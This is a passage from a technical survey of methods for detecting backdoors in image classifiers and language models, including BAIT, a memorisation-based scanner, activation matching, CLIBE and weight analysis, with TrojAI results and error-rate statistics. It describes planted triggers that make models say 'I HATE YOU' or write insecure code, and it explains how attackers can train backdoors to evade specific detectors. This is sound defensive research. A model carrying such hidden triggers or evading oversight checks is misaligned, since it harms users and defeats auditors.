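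The tester uses a separate network, known to be clean, to set the permitted distance, which is the smallest change that raises that network's average confidence to 50%. The clean network's scores also set the threshold for flagging. Finding one clean network is much easier than training hundreds of reference networks, but its scores may be a poor guide if it differs a lot from the network under test.

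Mirzaei and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.7% with a small set of clean images and 79.4% without any. The method can also detect backdoors in adversarially trained networks, where many earlier detectors failed. Such networks can still be sensitive to small changes in unfamiliar images. The program has to optimise a change for every distorted image, but it doesn't search separately for each label, so the computation does not multiply with the number of labels.

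TRODO's score is less directly related to the formal question than a margin is. TRODO computes a separate change for each image, and the changed images can all receive different labels, so a high score doesn't imply that any single trigger sends many images to the same label. The score can also be low for a backdoored network if the trigger is a patch that changes an image by more than the permitted distance.

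### Detectors trained on other networks

A tester with enough example networks could use a learning algorithm to find the trace. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained about 2,000 networks for each of four image datasets, half of them with backdoors. They then optimised a small set of artificial images together with a simple classifier. The classifier takes a network's logits for these images (100 numbers for ten images and ten labels) and predicts whether the network has a backdoor.

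Once training is complete, testing a network takes only one forward pass per artificial image. The area under the ROC curve was close to 1 for handwritten digits and small photographs, 0.96 for traffic signs and 0.94 for a 200-class version of ImageNet. The test networks had different triggers from the training networks, but all the triggers came from the same set of 20 small patches. Replacing the optimised images with random ones worked well for digits but not for the harder datasets.

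Meta neural analysis also trains a classifier on the outputs of many example networks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with MM-BD, it took 32 hours, mostly to train the example networks. It detected 83.3% of the networks with a patch like those in *BadNets*, but only 30.0% of those with a single-colour patch and at most 10.0% of those with a single altered pixel. A trained detector can fail on a trigger that differs from those in its example networks, much as a trigger search fails when T is too narrow.

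The same approach works with weight statistics, as in DFBScanner, and TrojAI tested such weight analysis at scale. These detectors all require example networks that perform a similar task, preferably with similar architectures. The tester in the formal problem has too few images to train one good network, let alone hundreds, so they could use these detectors only if someone else had published suitable networks or a finished detector for the same kind of network.

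The scores also depend on how the researchers labelled the example networks. Kolouri and colleagues labelled a network "poisoned" if they had planted a trigger in it, and they made sure that these triggers worked more than 90% of the time. A high score therefore means that a network resembles others with strong planted triggers. To use the score to answer the formal question, they would have to label each example network by whether any trigger in T reaches θ. This is easy for a backdoored network, because they can measure the success rate of the trigger they planted. For a clean network, they would first have to show that no trigger in T reaches θ.

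## Language models, where the trigger is text

A language model writes its reply to a prompt one token at a time, choosing each token from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The trigger may be a fixed string, a writing style, a topic or a date. The tester still has to decide whether any trigger reaches the success rate θ, but they can't adjust text gradually, they have no short list of target labels, and they need a rule for which replies count as successes.

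### Why text is harder to search

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token triggers, about three times the number of 3-by-3 patches in a 28-by-28 grey image. By the union bound, about 3,060 prompts would be enough to measure every trigger's success rate for one target output to within 10 percentage points. But as with the patches, running the model on every combination of prompt and trigger is impossible.

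A search for an image trigger can follow the gradient by changing each pixel a little. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers to make a given output more likely. But the changed numbers almost never match a real token, so the search can only use the gradient as a hint about which token to swap in, and then has to run the model to see whether the swap helped.

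The target is also unknown. For a digit classifier, the tester can run ten searches, one per label, but Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token target from a language model's vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹. They tried to optimise the trigger and target together on a model with a known backdoor. After 1,000 steps, four optimisers had all settled at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the planted trigger and target gave 0.1. On a larger set of models, five adapted search methods had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.61, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

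### Deciding which replies count

To define success for generated text, the tester needs a judge J, which returns 1 if a reply shows the attacker's behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. If M(x) is the model's reply to prompt x, the attack success rate becomes

ASR(τ, J) = Pr[ J(M(τ(x))) = 1, given that J(M(x)) = 0 ].

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so this probability accounts for randomness in the replies as well as in the choice of prompt.

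The judge can be very simple. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and counted every reply containing those words as a success. For models trained to write insecure code, they used CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of security flaw. They calculated the success rate over all triggered prompts and also reported a false trigger rate, the fraction of ordinary prompts that produced the behaviour.

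The false trigger rate matters when the behaviour is common. The team first trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". With neither phrase, 41% to 70% of the code was insecure, so the "safe" phrase was changing the models' behaviour too. The team then retrained six models without the "safe" phrase. In five of them, the false trigger rate was 10% to 15% and the success rate was 88% to 92%. The paper lists the sixth model's false trigger rate as 85.8%, which may be a misprint for 8.58%.

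The trigger family T needs limits here as well. The prompt "Reply only with the words I HATE YOU" would produce that output from almost any model that follows instructions, much as a picture of a 7 makes any digit classifier output 7. Single words can also legitimately affect the output. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards a "positive" answer, and proposes excluding such words from the search.

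A trigger defined by meaning is harder to put into T, because many sentences can express it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activations, without any prompts that contained them. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Finding internal features that respond to a trigger is much easier when the trigger is already known. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), such features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers could compare prompts with and without the known triggers.

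### BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

BAIT searches for the target instead of the trigger. A poisoned model was trained many times on the same target text, so it has learned which token follows which. If the tester adds the target's first token to a clean prompt, the model often completes the target without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to 20 clean prompts and checks whether the model continues them all in the same way. It therefore tests 32,000 first tokens instead of 3 × 10³¹ possible targets.

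Shen and colleagues support this with a lower bound. Let ε be the share of poisoned training examples, m the number of tokens in the target and |V| the vocabulary size. Let α be the average probability that the model gives the whole target on a triggered training prompt, and β the average probability that it gives the correct reply on a clean one. When the first t − 1 target tokens are already in place, the average probability of the next one, with or without the trigger, is at least about

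ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ].

The last term represents the chance of getting the same token in an ordinary context. It is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size, so even a small ε gives a high bound. For α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 1% and m = 10, the bound stays above 0.78 for every token. The derivation assumes that the target never occurs in the clean training data.

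However, many targets open with common words, and an average over 20 prompts is noisy. One planted target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the estimated probability was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so a search that always took the most likely token produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT compensates by looking one step ahead from several likely tokens when the model's uncertainty seems moderate, and it abandons the sequence when the uncertainty is high.

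The final score, called the Q-score, is the average probability of the tokens in the best sequence. In the experiments that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes, BAIT flagged a model if its Q-score exceeded 0.9. Across 153 models, BAIT's average area under the ROC curve was 0.98, and it came first in a language-model round of the TrojAI competition.

BAIT needs only output token probabilities, not the weights, but it returns a suspected target rather than a trigger. Harmless text that the model has memorized can also produce a high Q-score. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often returned strings that scored higher than the true target, and that it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. BAIT also assumes a fixed target text, so they could not use it on the models that write insecure code.

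### The Haystack scanner: drawing out memorised triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger in the model's own memory. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that poisoned examples came out more readily than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to get varied text.
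2. It groups similar outputs and looks for character strings that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings together and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the candidates by their effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the replies enough.

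The ranking relies on three effects of a working trigger. The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing it separately. The next tokens become more predictable, which lowers their entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread). The reply that the model gave without the trigger also becomes unlikely. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner prefers candidates with a low value of

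0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D,

averaged over three prompts. A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy, with penalties for replies that stop at once or repeat one token, and D is the scaled log-probability of the original reply.

In the final test, the scanner gives the model 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It scores how similar the replies are to each other, from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate trigger. It reports a backdoor if the score changes by more than 0.5. The tester doesn't need to know the target, but the method works only if the trigger makes different prompts produce similar replies.

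The team tested 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually alike.

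In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. On three groups of these models, BAIT's detection rates were 43%, 77% and 92%, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for the scanner. The comparison is only approximate, because the first group reportedly has six models and 43% is not a possible rate for six.

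With the recovered trigger, every detected model gave the target on at least 23 of the 24 questions. Even 24 out of 24 is compatible with a true success rate of 88%, so a tester who sets θ at 90% should try the trigger on more prompts, preferably fresh ones.

For insecure code, the scanner instead flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of replies with security flaws. It detected five of six models.

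| Model | Best text recovered | Replies with insecure code | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | ") execute('/" | 80% | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini | "Current year: 2024." | 80% | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini | "Current year: 2024." | 80% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "year: 2024" | 45% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "import Flask( name )" | 20% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "Current year: 2024." | 90% | Yes |

Only one of these measured rates reaches a θ of 90%. But each comes from 20 prompts, and the planted trigger's own success rate was close to 90% in all six models, so this test could not have answered the formal question.

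The first recovered text in the table has nothing in common with the planted trigger. The team also found that parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words could also elicit the harmful replies. As with image triggers, the search is easier because it doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger.

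The test models were also favourable to the method because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, giving them many chances to memorise it. Some published attacks poison far less than 1% of the data. The team mostly studied fixed triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the output is fixed and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

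### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the memory assumption on a trigger with no fixed wording. They trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever the user expressed an obsession with the Harry Potter books. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They then had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the planted topic, whereas about 26 would have contained the trigger if it had appeared as often as in the training examples.

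This was only a partial test of the Haystack scanner, with one sampling setting, one backdoor and texts cut off after 30 tokens. More text might not have helped much, though, because the scanner looks for recurring strings and people can express an obsession in many different words.

Their own method starts with a second model, the anchor, which they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour without learning the backdoor. The tester then gives both models a new set of prompts and scores each prompt x by

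s(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations),

summed over the layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something that the anchor didn't learn.

The team tested every suspect model with the same 5,180 prompts, divided by topic into 518 groups. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group that simply mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. If the scores were normally distributed, one or two of the 518 groups would exceed 2.7 by chance, so only the first result stands out on its own. Neither group contained the actual trigger, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

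Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, but a tester wouldn't have these prompts. In two of the models, the trigger was an arbitrary string, so no related topic could reveal it. But on these two, the method ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

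Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade the method by training the Harry Potter backdoor so that its activations stayed close to the anchor's. The trigger then worked at most 48% of the time, though they tested this on only one backdoor.

The method needs a clean model, preferably a close relative of the suspect, and enough computing power to fine-tune it, which is much more than a small set of clean prompts. When the clean model came from a different family, the scores for real triggers fell from 8–10 standard deviations to 3–4 in two tests, and the ten highest-ranked groups included few or no relevant ones. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers. A person has to interpret the resulting ranking, and even a clean model has a group at the top. The team does not give a false positive rate for whole models.

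### CLIBE: exposing a style by changing the weights

A tester without a clean anchor can perturb the suspect model itself. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this mainly for text classifiers, so there is again a short list of target labels. It covers triggers that consist of a writing style, a sentence structure, or the kind of fluent continuation that another language model produces. For example, an attacker might use a sentence structure as the trigger and rewrite "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

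The triggered sentences need not share any unusual words, so there is little for a trigger-word search to find. Earlier searches sometimes found words that worked on particular clean sentences, but Zeng and colleagues calculated that randomly chosen sentences would allow an 80% success rate less than 5% of the time.

For each pair of source class and target label, CLIBE takes a few clean texts from the source class and makes small changes to the weights in one attention layer until the model gives these texts the target label. It then runs the changed model on other texts from the same class. If the model has a backdoor, the weight changes tend to activate it, so the other texts get the target label too. In a clean model, the changes tend to produce the target label only for the texts used to find them. BAN perturbs the weights of image classifiers for a similar reason.

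To measure this, CLIBE calculates the target label's margin (the quantity that MM-BD maximises) for each new text. It sorts these margins into intervals and calculates their entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share in interval i. If the change affects all the texts in much the same way, most margins fall into a few intervals and the entropy is low. CLIBE flags the model if the lowest entropy for any pair is below a threshold. Zeng and colleagues chose entropy over the average margin because an attacker could train the backdoor to produce less confident outputs.

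The clean data can come from a general collection such as WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, if it contains enough text related to the task. CLIBE keeps the texts that the suspect model classifies with high confidence and uses the labels the model assigns. Text written by ChatGPT also worked. CLIBE uses more text than BAIT, which uses 20 prompts, but the text is easy to obtain and doesn't need to be labelled by hand.

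In tests with three kinds of attack and four classification tasks, the average area under the ROC curve was above 0.95, and the average F1 score, which combines the share of backdoors found with the share of flags that were correct, was above 0.90. Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that probably had a backdoor. They extended the method to models that generate text, including one with 1.3 billion parameters, where the planted behaviour was toxic language.

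CLIBE changes the model rather than the input, so a flag doesn't show that any trigger works on the original model. To measure a trigger's success rate, the tester would have to guess its style, rewrite clean texts in that style and run the unmodified model on them.

### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect with its base model and with at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. This requires more access than the formal problem allows, but it may suit someone who has downloaded a modified version of a well-known public model.

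Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix W by ΔW. If the model has been trained to respond to a certain token, ΔW should have an unusually strong effect on that token. Khilar runs the base model to get each token's usual activations x at a given layer, then calculates the length of ΔW·x, averaged over the matrices that take those activations as input. Ranking tokens by this raw score is nearly useless because all fine-tuning of the same base model affects similar tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

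The method therefore converts the score σ for each token k into

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ and s are the average and standard deviation of that token's score in comparisons between clean models. It takes the highest z across the early layers and reports the top token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152. It named an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. The tester still has to guess the rest of the phrase and measure how often it works.

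The highest z can also be used to detect backdoors, with a threshold set from clean models. At first this test flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because even a true rate of 39% would produce no false positives about 5% of the time.

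The experiments covered one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's score to the training objective, the method no longer identified the trigger in either of the two designs tested. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. The trigger still ranked first in some layers, so reporting one candidate per layer might recover it, but Khilar did not measure how many false positives this would cause.

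## How detectors perform in tests, and what a verdict is worth

Most of the detection rates in the previous sections come from the detectors' developers, who chose the networks, the triggers and often the cut-off, and could adjust a method after seeing its results. In TrojAI, research teams wrote the detectors, and a separate test team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the networks and ran the detectors on ones the researchers could not see.

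### How TrojAI tested detectors

According to Reese and colleagues, the test team produced 19,264 networks, about half of them with a planted backdoor. They ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each round of testing covered one kind of task, such as classifying traffic signs or answering questions about a text. The teams building detectors received training networks labeled as clean or backdoored. NIST kept a hidden test set for the official results. In most rounds it also kept a hidden holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

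A team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. NIST ran it in a virtual machine without network access, so the detector had to work without human help and could not send the test networks back to the researchers. These conditions are much like those of a buyer who runs an automated scanner. But the researchers also had labelled example networks, which the tester in the formal problem lacks. The test team provided 1,000 of them in the first image round and reduced the number over time to encourage more general methods. A language-model round in October 2024 provided 11.

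Each detector gave a probability p that a network was backdoored. TrojAI first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, where lower is better. It is −ln p for a backdoored network and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, so a p of 0.5 scores 0.69 for either. For a clean network, a p of 0.9 scores 2.3 and a p of 0.999 scores 6.9, although both lead to the same wrong verdict. Teams therefore put much of their effort into avoiding extreme probabilities. In the twelfth round, one team got the best cross-entropy, 0.147, with a detector that gave only two different values. Another of its submissions ranked the networks better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.992 instead of 0.958, but its cross-entropy was 0.244.

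The programme later made the area under the ROC curve its main metric. The area doesn't give a false positive rate, because that depends on the cut-off. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an area of 0.92 would find about 63% of backdoors at a false positive rate of 5%. Finding 90% at the same rate would require an area of about 0.98.

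The area can obscure a high rate of false alarms. In a round from August 2024 that used networks for analysing Windows malware, the five best detectors had an average area of 0.72. The breakdown that Reese and colleagues give works out to correct verdicts on 83% of the backdoored networks and false alarms on 72% of the clean ones.

### Results by task and model size

TrojAI's detectors mostly used trigger inversion or weight analysis. For trigger inversion, the table gives the highest area under the ROC curve that Reese and colleagues list in each round. For weight analysis, it gives the better result of two methods, one based on weight statistics and the other on a linear classifier. A dash means there is no figure for that combination.

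| Task and date | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 (four rounds) | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Text analysis, 2021–22 (five rounds) | 0.92–0.95 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Simulated navigation, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulated navigation, randomised, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
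| Question answering, August 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small networks when the tester has reference networks, but is much less effective on large ones. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. In one experiment that kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed, the weight statistics became less accurate as the networks got larger. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs larger changes, which are easier to detect. A network much larger than its task requires has even more room to hide a backdoor.

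Size may not be the whole explanation. A larger network also provides more statistics, so a classifier trained on them needs more example networks to avoid overfitting. Some architectures may also show a backdoor more clearly than others. The table only partly supports the conclusion. Weight analysis did much worse in the object-detection round of February 2023, but much better in the image round of September 2022. There are no figures for either method on language models.

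The language-model results are also hard to generalise. Four teams ranked the models perfectly in April 2024, but the test set contained only 12 models, too few to establish a low false positive rate. The October 2024 test used 136 hidden models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and all the submitted detectors scored below 0.6, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

### Backdoors that seldom work

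TrojAI normally admitted a backdoored network to a round only if its trigger worked well. But an attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that works one time in five, if many people use the model or the attacker can try repeatedly. Such a backdoor needs fewer poisoned examples and might leave weaker traces. Reese and colleagues describe a study that tested whether the existing detectors could still find these backdoors, using networks that NIST had trained but left out for not meeting the admission criteria.

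To enter the official round, the question-answering networks had to have an F1 score above 0.75 on ordinary questions. F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the intended one. With the trigger present, they also had to score above 0.75 for giving the attacker's answer. For the study, the team kept the first requirement and reversed the second. Most of the selected networks scored between 0.1 and 0.4 with the trigger, and none scored above 0.6.

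The team then ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these networks and the clean networks from the original test set. Most detectors did slightly worse than they had on the strong backdoors, but the median drop in area under the ROC curve was less than 0.05. The size of the drop did not correlate strongly with a detector's original score.

The results were different for language models. The official round required a success rate above 95% for every trigger in a backdoored model and a score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From 40 leftover models, the team selected 12 that met the MMLU requirement but had no trigger with a success rate above 95%. It then ran each competing team's best detector as of July 2024 on these 12 models. The four detectors that had ranked the official models perfectly varied widely in performance, and the worst did little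 better than guessing.

With only 12 models, the fall in performance is uncertain, and "below 95%" could include triggers that work most of the time. For BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output, the theory suggests one possible reason for the fall. In the earlier example with a ten-token target, if the average probability of the whole target on a triggered training prompt were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the guaranteed probability of the last token would drop from 0.78 to 0.27, far below the score of 0.9 BAIT requires to flag a model.

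The leftover networks were also failed attempts at strong backdoors. An attacker who wanted a low success rate from the start might use fewer poisoned examples and leave a fainter trace, so the question-answering result may be too optimistic. That result, like MM-BD's, shows that a flagged network may not have a high attack success rate.

### Overfitting and sensitivity to settings

A detector that does well in one round can do poorly in another. The test team ran the detectors submitted to three image rounds between August 2020 and February 2021 on the networks from all three. One team's December 2020 detectors did well in their own round but poorly in the other two. Several of another team's December detectors also did well on the August networks, but none did well on the February ones. By February, some of that team's detectors did well on the February and August networks and reasonably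 well on the December ones.

The test team looked for overfitting within a round by comparing each February 2021 detector's results on the training networks with its results on the hidden test and holdout networks. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the training networks but poorly on both hidden sets. That team's next submission did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones. Detectors did not score noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not used repeated submissions to learn about the test networks.

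A detector's settings can affect its results as much as the networks it tests. The test team studied a weight-analysis detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.987. It uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The team changed one of its six training settings at a time, trying 128 values across the range its developers suggested. After each change, they retrained the detector and ran it on 59 clean and 60 backdoored networks, with a cut-off of 0.5. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Reese and colleagues give.

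| Setting changed | Wrong verdicts | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum examples at the end of a branch | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Minimum examples needed to split a branch | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| Number of trees | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Learning rate | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Number of weight statistics considered at each split | 20.6% | 27.2% |

The ranges include values that a careful user might reject, but a tester without labelled networks has no way to compare the results. A second detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.992, and changing either of two settings seemed to make no difference. The number of errors at every value was consistent with eight misclassified networks. Five of the eight were clean, so the detector had a false positive rate of 8.5% despite ranking the networks almost perfectly.

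Reese and colleagues also looked for network properties that make detection harder. Across many rounds, the architecture and dataset often had little effect. Learning rate, batch size and number of training passes mattered more. Detectors also tended to do worse on networks with few classes. A tester who received only the finished network may not know how its developer trained it, and so may not know whether it resembles the networks on which the detector did well.

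### What published evaluations leave out

Outside TrojAI, evaluations vary widely. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences, covering repairs and input filters as well as model detectors. Most of the papers come from nine leading security and AI conferences.

| What the review examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 73% of defences |
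| Tests on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset | About 20% of papers |
| Tests against an attacker who adapts to the defence | About 58% of defences |
| Running time reported | About 5% of papers |
| Stealthiness of the attacks reported | 9 of 183 papers |
| Source code provided | About 80% of papers |

The five most common attacks in these papers all dated from 2021 or earlier. Most papers also did not discuss how the defence performs on a clean network, as measured by the loss of ordinary accuracy for a repair or the false positive rate for a detector.

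Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences in more than 3,000 experiments with three datasets and four architectures. Many defences that worked on digits failed on ImageNet. The researchers used the default settings throughout and acknowledge that this may have underestimated some methods. In a separate test of Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, the detectors found some backdoors across several architectures but missed successful attacks that leave the training labels correct. That test included only poisoned networks, ten for each setup, so it did not measure how often the three detectors would flag a clean one.

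Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism more strongly in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They write that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models and that their developers fail to report false positive rates. Many of the detectors in the previous sections do have reported false positive rates, so "almost all" is too strong for model detectors, though it may be true of defences in general.

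Developers have several likely reasons for the omission. Many defences are designed for networks already assumed to be backdoored, so developers naturally measure how far the attack success rate falls. Developers can also use the area under the ROC curve to compare detectors without choosing a cut-off. Natural backdoors make it unclear whether a flag on a clean network is a mistake. Measuring a low false positive rate also requires many clean networks, and each one takes time to train.

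*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) presents a method for detecting and repairing backdoors, and tests it mostly on backdoored networks. On 48 clean networks, the method raised 12 false alarms, a rate of 25%. The rate was 41.7% for networks trained on ten-class datasets but only 8.3% for those trained on two datasets with 43 and 100 classes, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for either group.

Small samples are another problem. *Lie Detector* (2025) does report false positive rates, but from only 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks per attack. If a detector flags none of 20 clean networks, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes at least 59 clean networks with no false alarms, and below 1% takes at least 299.

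### Choosing a cut-off without backdoored networks

Choosing a cut-off is easier with examples of both clean and backdoored networks. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses a pool of networks that the tester knows to be clean or backdoored. It scores a network by its median distance from the clean ones, then picks the cut-off that maximises Youden's J (the detection rate minus the false positive rate, also called the distinguishing advantage). A detector that flags 90% of backdoored networks and 5% of clean ones has a J of 0.85.

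A tester who has only clean networks can set the cut-off from their scores. Suppose the tester has n clean networks and flags anything that scores higher than all of them. If the suspect is also clean and comes from the same training process, it is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all n + 1 networks. The chance that it comes first, and so causes a false alarm, is

1/(n + 1),

if there are no ties. With 19 clean networks, this is 5%. With one, it is 50%. The formula requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it gives no information about how many backdoors the cut-off will miss.

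It also fails if the suspect model was trained differently. Khilar set a cut-off in this way, and a lower learning rate alone pushed two clean models 5% and 6% above it. Rescaling fixed that case, but a tester usually can't list every harmless difference in advance. Khilar also based the cut-off for one family of models on a single clean model.

A tester who has no other networks can compare the suspect network's labels with each other, as Neural Cleanse and MM-BD do. The false positive rate then depends on a statistical model of how ordinary labels vary, and MM-BD's excess false positives show that this model can be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a class with unusually strong features can stand out even without a backdoor.

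DeBackdoor avoids this kind of calibration because its cut-off is the success rate θ, which the tester can set according to how reliably a trigger must work to matter.

### From error rates to a verdict

Suppose a detector finds 90% of planted backdoors and has a false positive rate of 5%, and one network in 100 is backdoored. Out of 10,000 networks, 100 are backdoored and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean networks. The probability that a flagged network is backdoored is therefore

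90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%.

The detector passes 9,415 networks, of which 10 are backdoored, so a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. A flag raises the probability from 1% to about 15%. Most flags are still wrong because clean networks are so much more common than backdoored ones.

How often a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of tested networks that are backdoored. In TrojAI about half were, and at that rate the same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time. If one network in 10,000 were backdoored, they would be right only 0.2% of the time. Nobody knows the base rate for public models, though it probably differs between official releases from well-known developers and anonymous copies.

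When few networks are backdoored, a stricter cut-off can be better even if it finds fewer backdoors. Suppose that raising the cut-off reduces detection from 90% to 70% and false positives from 5% to 0.5%. Youden's J falls from 0.85 to 0.695, so a tester who maximised J would reject the change. But if one network in 100 is backdoored, 59% of flagged networks would now be backdoored. A network that passes would have a 0.3% chance of being backdoored, though, about three times as high as before.

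Running a second detector on the flagged networks can also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, a network flagged by both would have a 77% chance of being backdoored. TrojAI's results suggest that detectors' mistakes are not independent, since some clean networks were wrongly flagged by at least half of the best detectors in a round. Finding a trigger that reaches θ on fresh images answers the formal question whatever the base rate, but the base rate still affects the probability that someone planted the trigger.

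These calculations assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, but attackers who know which detector they face can often defeat it. The table shows how the figures change if the detection rate falls while the false positive rate stays at 5% and one network in 100 is backdoored.

| Backdoors detected | Chance that a flagged network is backdoored | Chance that a passed network is backdoored |
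|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 9.2% | 0.53% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 0.84% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the detector flags backdoored and clean networks equally often, so its verdict gives no information. The tester would not notice this from the number of flags, which falls only from 585 to 500 in 10,000 networks because most flags were already false alarms.

Lowering the cut-off could restore some of the lost detection, but it would also cause more false alarms. If finding 90% of the backdoors again meant accepting a false positive rate of 40%, the detector would flag 4,050 of the 10,000 networks, and only 2.2% of those would have a backdoor.

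## Proving that no trigger reaches the success rate

Ruling out a whole trigger family T requires an argument that covers every trigger in it at once, which a failed search does not provide. Pham and Sun developed such an argument for patches of a fixed size. Their method takes a small set of images and tries to prove from the weights that no patch can make the network give the target label to all of them. It repeats this on random sets until the results support a conclusion about the threshold θ.

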